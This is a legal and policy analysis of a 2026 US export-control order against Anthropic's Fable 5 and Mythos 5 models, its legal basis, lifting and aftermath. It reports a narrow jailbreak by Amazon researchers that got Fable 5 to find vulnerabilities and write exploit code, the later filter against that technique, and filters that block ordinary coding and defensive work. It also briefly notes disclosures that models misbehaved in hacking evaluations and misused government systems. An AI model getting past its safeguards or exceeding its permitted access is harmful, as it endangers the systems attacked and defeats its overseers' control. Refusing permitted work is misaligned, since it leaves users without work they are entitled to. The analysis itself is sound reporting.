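The statute, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One example it gives is informing a company that it needs a licence, so the Secretary can lawfully impose such a control by letter. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

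But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a lengthy procedure. Several departments must take part, officials must consider how controls would affect American development of the technology, and the public must have a chance to comment. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

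Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters don't require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). His answer doesn't explain how Fable 5 became an identified technology. The Commerce Department may have made an earlier identification broad enough to include it, or may read "interim" as permission to act before the procedure ends. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which applies the interim controls to technology already identified.

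Another obstacle in section 4817 has had less attention. The section expressly forbids the Secretary to use this power on anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as books and films. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, treats this protection as absent from export regulations, which is true of the regulations in general but not of section 4817. Whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials is an open question, and one customer has already raised it in court.

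The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use an exemption for software that a company has already distributed widely. This looks less promising, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them received a copy. If Anthropic argues that using a model is not possessing it, the company can't easily claim to have distributed it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both of Lutnick's powers apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under the 2018 act, "export" includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. When a customer in Berlin uses Fable 5, only the customer's question and the model's answer cross the border.

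*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the answers and the use of the running model. The law is different for each.

The weights are the easiest case, because sending them abroad or giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would plausibly be an export of technology. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

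The government has a respectable argument for controlling the models' answers. The EAR defines technology broadly, as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. If Fable 5 gave someone abroad the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that information would have crossed the border. An earlier article in Just Security made the same point about missile guidance code and radar designs, which a foreign adversary can get out of a model without access to its weights. So a licence requirement for certain kinds of answer might survive in court. But Lutnick's letter restricts the models as a whole. It doesn't identify any controlled product that their answers would help someone build, and most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with controlled products.

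BIS's own past opinions are the main difficulty in treating use of the running model, the part that mattered to customers, as an export. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce with it. In 2011 it extended that reasoning, advising that the foreign technicians who run such services don't need deemed-export licences. In 2014 it advised that letting people use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

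The government can reply that the opinions answered particular companies' questions about ordinary software. Latham & Watkins, writing before the order, also described them as fact-specific and never meant as a complete set of rules. An agency can change its position on a new technology, but it usually has to explain why, and the letter doesn't mention the change.

The rules for foreigners inside the United States are narrower still. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, a guide for scientists, notes that the regulation also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. A company may therefore give a foreign engineer in Texas a working program without making a deemed export of its source code. It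 would be odd if letting the same engineer send questions to a program on someone else's computer were treated as a deemed export.

The best answer to this is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough use lets a rival reproduce much of a model, then use starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations still exempt object code. The comparison is good but not perfect, because a well-funded lab can automate distillation at scale. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on mass querying more readily than a ban on a single question from a student.

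In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, and the bill then went to the Senate. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read this as a sign that BIS lacks that power under current law. A pending bill is weak evidence of what an older law means, since legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify existing law. The opinions and the definition of release are better evidence that the order went beyond the statute.

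Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the judge to vacate the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

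### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The United States had already tried once to control exports of AI models, using a more conventional approach. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of certain advanced models to the export control list. BIS applied the model controls only to closed-weight models and made exceptions for exports to destinations that raised no security concerns.

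Companies had 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation", and BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but the announcement came nearly four months after he did. BIS promised to publish a formal notice later. In June 2026 Mayer Brown still described the rule as one the government had chosen not to enforce, which is slightly different from repealing it.

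The Biden rule looks cautious compared with the order in Lutnick's letter. It controlled the export of model weights, so it would not have affected a customer in Berlin who only asked a model questions. It was also published, so any lab could work out whether its models were covered. Lutnick's order applied to the use of two named models from one company, took effect the same evening and made no exception for allies. The administration had dropped the Biden rule as too burdensome, then imposed a broader restriction without publishing a rule.

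As an alternative, Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified which abilities worried it, it could put models with those abilities in a temporary category on the control list. Other labs would then know the limit before they released a model.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's researchers got far enough past Fable 5's safeguards for the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its first account, on June 12, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It did not disclose the exploit code until June 30.

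Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

The result for Kimi K2.7 weakens the case for the order the most. Lutnick's legal ground was the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. If a Chinese model can do everything in Amazon's report, barring foreigners from Fable 5 doesn't keep any of those capabilities from Chinese military intelligence.

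Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the results. The tests cover only the tasks in Amazon's report, so they don't prove that the safeguards are sound, and an official could fairly worry about what else the same weakness might expose. Underneath its safeguards, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

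The jailbreak's reach is better evidence on that point. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one particular behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It classed Amazon's as narrow, and by June 30 nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. Anthropic had also set the model's filters to refuse many harmless security requests, so that a small breach would expose only harmless material, and it says Amazon's finding fell within that margin. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has published nothing to confirm this, but Anthropic would have taken a risk by inventing it while negotiating with the agency.

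### The government's reasons and the replies

Officials gave differing reasons for the order. The letter cites the danger from foreign military intelligence but offers no supporting facts, and Anthropic complained that it contained no specific details of the concern. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, blamed Anthropic. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

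Wanting a few weeks to repair American systems is the most persuasive of these reasons, because a delay can help defenders even if every model is eventually jailbroken. But the order suits that purpose badly, since a ban on foreigners leaves American criminals with the model, and the shutdown that followed took it away from American defenders. Whether Sacks's version is right depends on what officials asked Anthropic to do and how long they gave it, which the House members also wanted to know.

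Kessler told the July hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI had studied Amazon's technique before June 12. According to Anthropic, CAISI's later verdict favours the company.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard. It argued that no lab can make a model that nobody will ever jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases if the rule applied to every lab. Reddie agreed that perfect resistance is impossible. The government could answer that it was applying a stricter standard only to models with Mythos 5's abilities, where a small gap matters more. But it never said so, and a lab can't design a product to meet an unstated standard. Anthropic agreed that the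 government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

In an open letter on June 14, more than 80 security executives and experts from firms including Nvidia and Adobe asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions. Their opinion deserves weight because they would have to deal with the attacks the government feared. But they also have an interest in keeping a tool that finds flaws before attackers do, and most of them had presumably not seen any classified evidence the government had.

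Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the complaint began with Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and Commerce officials were meeting Anthropic's engineers within days. Hostility may have made the government more willing to take a drastic step, but the public record doesn't show that it was the reason for the order.

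Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter against Amazon's technique and made promises about future models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The department did not withdraw the legal theory behind the order, and Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model.

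## What Anthropic promised before the restrictions were lifted

The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in two steps, on June 26 and June 30, 2026. Both times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic and cited promises the company had made. In the first letter, he cited a promise about the restricted models. By the second letter, the promise also covered future models, so it now matters to customers who have never used Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

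### Mythos 5 returns for approved organisations

Anthropic sent Tom Brown, a co-founder and its chief compute officer, to negotiate. Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. That report supports the administration's claim that officials had asked before they gave an order.

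In the June 26 letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Wingrove and Metz counted about 200 firms using Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, so many of them probably had to keep waiting. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

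Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so an organisation on it needed continuing consent from both the Commerce Department and Anthropic. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", but he did not explain what that involved. "Covered Models" was his name for the restricted models and is unrelated to the covered frontier models of the June executive order.

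### Both models cleared

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer either model abroad or to foreigners in the United States, according to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on July 1. Anthropic gave no date for customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but said it would restore their access as quickly as possible.

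Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", four weeks after Trump's executive order disclaimed any approval requirement.

It is not clear which change satisfied the officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* raised this question in particular about access by foreign nationals. The ban on foreigners ended even though none of the promises that Lutnick or Anthropic described involves checking a user's nationality. This suggests that the jailbreak worried officials more than the nationality of ordinary users did.

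### Two lists of promises

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic in a June 30 letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic published its own list of four commitments the same day. The two lists overlap, but Anthropic offered more than Lutnick is reported to have asked for.

| Subject | Undertaking in Lutnick's letter | Commitment in Anthropic's post | Does it give access to future models? |
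|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and release | Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Early access to certain new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers | Yes in the post; the letter's undertaking covers future models but doesn't expressly mention access |
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and share the new safeguards for independent testing | To safeguards only |
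| Misuse | Report malicious activity | Notify officials of significant misuse, show them threat reports before publication and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws | No |
| Research | None reported | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research | No |
| Industry rules | None reported | Help develop a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation | No |

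Other accounts of the letter support the wording on future models. Spencer Fane described the promise as covering current and future releases, and the reporters Frenkel and Swanson also mentioned future models. Lutnick's phrase on June 26 covered only the restricted models. He may have been shortening a broader promise, but he was still withholding Fable 5 during those four days, so extending the promise to future models may well have been one of the conditions for its return.

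Some of the commitments predated the dispute. Anthropic described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The pledges of computing power and dedicated research teams look like a larger addition, but Anthropic gave no figures for either.

### Which future models the government gets to see

Anthropic promised early access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It didn't define the phrase. A new Claude that only caught up with OpenAI's strongest model would not qualify if the frontier is the best model from any lab, but it probably would if the frontier is Anthropic's own best model. A small, cheap model is unlikely to qualify either way.

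Anthropic's promise covers a broader subject than the executive order's hacking test, since biological weapons are also relevant to national security. But the promise might not cover a model that passes the government's hacking threshold if that model is no better than those already on sale. The NSA director sets the threshold under the order, while Anthropic apparently judges for itself whether a model advances the frontier.

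The order also sets an earlier deadline, because the government gets access before the first trusted partners do. Anthropic promised only that testing could take place before "broad release". It could give a model to partners first without breaking this promise, but doing so would not follow the order's procedure.

Anthropic did not specify how long the testers would have, so three days or three months would satisfy its wording. It did not promise to wait for their results or to hold back a model they considered unsafe, and it set no penalty for breaking its word. The post also does not specify which agencies would take part, or whether they would receive the weights rather than just a connection to Anthropic's servers.

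The government has no formal veto, so Anthropic could release a model over its objections. But the Commerce Department can respond with another export control letter, so the lack of a veto protects customers less than it seems to.

### What could bring the controls back

Lutnick ended the June 30 letter by reserving the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Spencer Fane).

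"Its commitments" most naturally means the three undertakings in the letter. On that reading, Anthropic could cut the computing power it offered for research without giving the department grounds to act. Refusing early access to a new model would be riskier. The letter apparently doesn't explicitly demand such access, but an official could call the refusal a failure to work with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic could reply that it was cooperating in other ways. The Commerce Secretary would decide who was right. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for that decision, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

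The changed-circumstances ground gives the department even more room, because customers could lose access even if Anthropic kept every promise. For example, a researcher might find a more serious jailbreak, or a foreign intelligence service might be caught using the model. Lutnick had reserved the same ground on June 26, before he added the one about broken commitments.

Lutnick probably didn't need the sentence. The department had imposed the June 12 controls without such a sentence, and it could presumably send another letter about these models or new ones, again without an interagency review. But the sentence connects current models to future ones. Anthropic's commitments cover future models, so a dispute over testing an unreleased model could become a reason to restrict one that customers already use.

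A court might reject new controls because the old ones had a weak legal basis. Customers would still have to cope with them for the days or weeks before a judge acted. The June controls lasted only 18 days, and the one known customer lawsuit was filed on the eleventh day.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that similar government actions could happen again and could damage its reputation with customers, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that such actions will happen again, although they had already happened once.

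Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised how the administration had reached it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes him on the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered Biden's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

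### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks forbidden requests. It targets the behaviour described in the Amazon researchers' report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the task to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic had used the same fallback at launch for some questions about hacking and biology.

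According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting past a filter that blocks exactly 99% of attempts at least once, and about a 10% chance with one that blocks 99.9%.

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse across them, so the true odds could be quite different. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to only one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would block a method that nobody had reported.

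According to Anthropic, CAISI considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. That is reassuring about Fable 5 but makes the government's decision harder to explain. If the old safeguards were that good, the new filter can't be the whole reason why the government considered the model too dangerous for foreigners on June 12 but safe for them on June 30. Anthropic's promises or the two weeks of talks must also have influenced the decision.

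Anthropic warned on June 30 that the new filter would send some of customers' routine coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8 while the company refined it. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the new filter to make the problem worse.

Some users thought the model had come back dumber. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking firm soon traced this to a classifier that was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8; Anthropic had not changed the weights. paddo wrote that this happened quietly, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic had announced the fallback and said it would notify users. Still, a business that had tested Fable 5 in early June and built a product around the results was getting different answers in July.

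Anthropic wanted governments and labs to have a common way to judge the next jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scoring system based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- How many kinds of attack does it make possible?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
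- How easily can someone find the technique?

Amazon's technique would score low on the question about existing tools, because weaker models could do the same things, and on the number of attacks, because Anthropic considered the technique narrow. An agreed scale like this could have given officials a stated threshold for action in June. But Anthropic proposed it to guide its own responses, and no published account of Lutnick's letter suggests that the department agreed to follow the scale.

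### How the promises worked for later models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. As before, they are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies a release, rated their overall hacking ability as the strongest of any model the company had released. They matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. This clearly seems to be a material advance in an area relevant to national security, so the promise of early access should have applied.

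It is difficult to establish whether the government received that access. Anthropic thanks external evaluators in the card's general description of outside testing but doesn't name a government agency. It may have had reasons not to, particularly if the tests were classified. CAISI had also stopped publishing its own results, and Anthropic never promised to tell the public when it gave officials a model.

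Paying users and customers of the three big cloud companies got Fable 5.1 on the day Anthropic announced it, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). If officials did test the model, they didn't delay its release after the announcement, though testing could have held up the announcement itself.

Mythos 5.1 was harder to get. tbreak reported that Anthropic was limiting the model to a set of US organisations while coordinating with the government on wider access in the US and abroad. Anthropic had described access to Mythos 5 in nearly the same terms on June 30. Yet the Commerce Department had withdrawn its licence requirement two months earlier, and no published order required Anthropic to keep foreign partners waiting. Caution about a powerful hacking tool could explain some of the delay, but the coordination with officials suggests that Anthropic was giving the government a say in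 who could use a future model, much as Lutnick's reference to future models had implied it would.

Anyone can now ask the public version, Fable 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a task similar to part of what the Amazon researchers needed a jailbreak to do in June. The safeguards still block writing exploit code, testing live systems by attacking them, and scanning compiled programs. According to Anthropic, as reported by tbreak, the hacking safeguards intervene about 60% less often per coding session than they did with Fable 5.

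The remaining safeguards measurably reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo attributed the gap to safeguards against hacking that interrupted unrelated tasks. Most customers still gained far more from the upgrade than they lost to the safeguards, since Fable 5 had scored 42.0%.

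On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes. Access seems to be shifting from a fixed group of US organisations to applicants Anthropic vets itself, though the government could still influence whom Anthropic accepts.

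The evidence of American government testing is no better for this release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the new system card, has separate headings for tests by METR and Britain's AI Security Institute but none for CAISI. The headings prove little about what happened in private, but they do mean that customers can more easily learn about British testing than about the American testing that Anthropic promised.

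Anthropic has been more open about incidents. In the September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about how its models had behaved during hacking evaluations. In October it disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems. Its promise to report "malicious activity" may cover only what users do, in which case Anthropic disclosed more than it had promised.

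Lutnick could also have cited the October disclosure as a changed circumstance to restore the controls. Instead, the White House told all AI companies to report such incidents, and Fable 5.2 went on general release a month later.

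## Citizenship requirements for the people who build the models

A nationality rule can restrict who uses a model, who develops it, or both. The June 12 order restricted both, covering Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States as well as its customers. A rule on users cuts off some customers. If the rule also limits who may train the next model, test it and repair its safeguards, even American customers may wait longer for it.

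Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that night that if other labs faced the same restriction, developing a frontier model might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. This slightly overstates the restriction, because the letter exempted permanent residents and allowed licence applications. But the rule behind the letter required officials to presume denial, so being able to apply made little difference for an engineer on a work visa.

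From June 26 to June 30, Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos 5 but needed a licence for Fable 5, the safer version of the same model. Lutnick seems to have written the June 26 letter to restore selected users' access to Mythos 5, without having decided what foreign engineers should work on.

The controls have ended, but what they mean for other labs is still disputed. Mayer Brown considered a broad reading possible, under which foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems could need licences, whether they work in the United States or abroad. A narrower reading is that the Commerce Department was worried only about how these models could help with hacking, and that ordinary development work at other labs is unaffected.

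### Talks about foreign researchers

While drafting Executive Order 14409, officials suggested limiting foreign employees' access to frontier models inside the labs, but the final text left this out. The Information reported this in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, which Dong Jing (董静) summarised for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, written by the former State Department lawyer Joe Khawam with Schnabel, attributes the omission to industry objections.

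OpenAI raised the subject with the government on its own in June. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also found the situation hard to interpret, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). The labs had the same interest in keeping their foreign researchers, but Dong reported that OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other labs, citing antitrust rules.

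The exemption for Anthropic's staff is the only known concession from that month. In early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards that would clarify who gets access to advanced models in the United States and abroad, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), which cited a Financial Times report. That description could include lab employees, though it fits customers better. No general citizenship rule for lab staff has become public since, either as a formal proposal or as an order.

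The administration can also reduce the number of foreign researchers through immigration policy. It imposed a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for H-1B visas, which let American employers hire foreigners for specialised jobs, but a federal judge blocked the fee. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 on some petitions. Anthropic warned investors in October that its positions on AI policy could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Such a visa decision could remove an engineer from a project even if the government made no rule about AI.

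### How many researchers come from abroad

No lab has made its own figures public, so the evidence comes from wider groups of researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite MacroPolo, a group that tracks where AI researchers come from, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions. If the 72% applies to that 38%, about 27% of the conference researchers studied in China and work in the United States.

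These figures don't measure the share of staff a citizenship rule would exclude. A researcher born in Shanghai may have become an American years ago, and an American who studied in London counts as foreign-educated. The conference figures also include university researchers. For Anthropic alone, 219 people were approved for H-1B visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman, but some may have left or become permanent residents, and the count omits people on other visas. A rule on "foreign persons" would probably affect well under 70% of staff. A citizens-only rule would affect more people because it would also apply to permanent residents and refugees.

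### Licences, clearances and hiring law

Export rules let a lab employ anyone who has the right to work, but they restrict what it may show some of those employees. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Where the technology needs a licence, the lab applies separately for each foreign employee and attaches a résumé, which officials check for the risk that the employee will pass the technology on. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide, and they can attach conditions to an approval. Exceptions exist for citizens of partner countries, but Khawam and Schnabel note that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens.

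AI models make this harder to manage because they can produce controlled information in response to a question, whereas a chip company can list which of its drawings are controlled. Khawam and Schnabel give the example of testing whether an unreleased model can help with chemical or biological weapons, which could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. Some answers might even fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules for military technology, and officials have a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese citizens. The lab can't always tell beforehand which rules will apply to an answer.

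Classified work requires a security clearance, which only the government can grant. Under a 1995 executive order, agencies normally clear only US citizens. Citizenship alone is not enough, because under their guidelines agencies also consider factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. A permanent resident can lawfully see export-controlled technology but normally cannot join a classified project.

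Hiring law, however, restricts citizenship requirements. The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020) forbids employers with more than three employees to discriminate by citizenship in hiring, recruitment for a fee or dismissal. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, and visa holders are not covered. An employer may prefer a citizen to a foreigner if the two are equally qualified.

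The law allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship when another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it, or when the attorney general determines that it is essential for doing business with a government agency. A lab would most likely qualify through a contract for classified work.

### How obeying one rule can break another

A lab that advertises a job for "US citizens only" because the work involves export-controlled technology has probably broken the hiring law. The Justice Department (2024) advises that the export rules contain no hiring requirements, so they don't trigger the law's exception. According to the National Law Review, the department first issued this advice alongside a settlement with General Motors, and also suggested that employers make clear to candidates that "U.S. persons" include more than citizens.

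Anthropic loosely paraphrased the June order as a ban on "foreign nationals", which could have misled labs in a similar way. A lab that dismissed its permanent residents on that basis would have gone beyond what the letter required, so the exception, which covers only what a legal instrument requires, would not have applied. Taking someone off a project is less clearly illegal, because the statute's prohibition refers to hiring and dismissal but not assignments. However, the statute also lets a judge order an employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments, so a lab couldn't rely on that omission.

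A lab may also want to hire a British engineer over a Chinese one because the British engineer is less likely to need a licence. That invites a claim of national-origin discrimination, which is banned separately, and the ban also protects visa holders. The exception in section 1324b for legal requirements mentions only citizenship. The lab could answer that its reason was the licence, not origin, but the licensing rules themselves treat the two engineers differently because of where they come from.

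State law complicates background checks. California, where most of the big labs are based, requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate to disclose its scope, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject.

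The penalties encourage labs to exclude too many people. Fines under the hiring statute start at $250 per person, before later adjustments, although a judge can also order the lab to hire the person with back pay. Lutnick threatened criminal penalties in his letter, which will worry a cautious company lawyer more than the statute.

### Staffing one restricted project

Suppose a lab in California needs another engineer to test whether an unreleased model can write hacking tools, and expects some of the model's answers to be export-controlled. A US citizen, a permanent resident who isn't yet eligible for citizenship, and a Chinese citizen on a work visa apply. The permanent resident is the best qualified. Which of them the lab can assign to the project depends on what restrictions apply to it.

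| Candidate | Export-controlled answers only | A letter like that of June 12 covers the model | A classified contract requires citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Can start | Can start | Can start after getting a clearance |
| Permanent resident | Can start | Can start | Excluded |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Needs a licence before seeing controlled answers | Needs a licence to use the model at all, and officials presume denial | Excluded |

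In the first case, the lab should hire the permanent resident. The two candidates are not equally qualified, so the lab can't use citizenship as a reason to choose the citizen. It may turn down the visa holder to avoid the licensing process. If the visa holder already works there, the lab can apply for a licence and meanwhile assign them related work that doesn't draw out controlled answers, such as building the software that records the results.

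A lab that used the letter in the second case as a reason to prefer the citizen over the permanent resident would be breaking the hiring law. Only the contract in the third case justifies choosing the citizen.

A permanent resident who had been eligible for citizenship for years without applying could still lawfully work with the controlled answers. But the lab could refuse to hire them because of their citizenship, since hiring law no longer protects them from that.

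Customers with foreign employees may have to do the same. Greenberg Traurig advises them to keep records of when they cut off access to a controlled model and which model they used instead.

### Vetting individuals by risk

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to judge each employee by the harm that person's access could cause, instead of barring foreigners as a group. Defence contractors and chipmakers already use technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel would adapt these plans to AI labs in three levels:

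- For most employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists.
- People who use unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would face scrutiny modelled on security clearances, with checks that continue throughout their employment.

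Labs would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. In other industries a log of opened files is enough, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

The plan would leave some Chinese citizens worse off than their colleagues. They would still need licences for controlled work, and Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to exclude them entirely from certain weapons tests. The questions about contacts could also exclude more people than Khawam and Schnabel intend. An engineer who visits parents in Chengdu every winter and calls them on Sundays would have to report regular travel and continuing contacts, as would many Chinese colleagues. If the lab treats those answers as disqualifying, it has in effect restored a nationality rule. The method works only if someone with good information decides which contacts matter.

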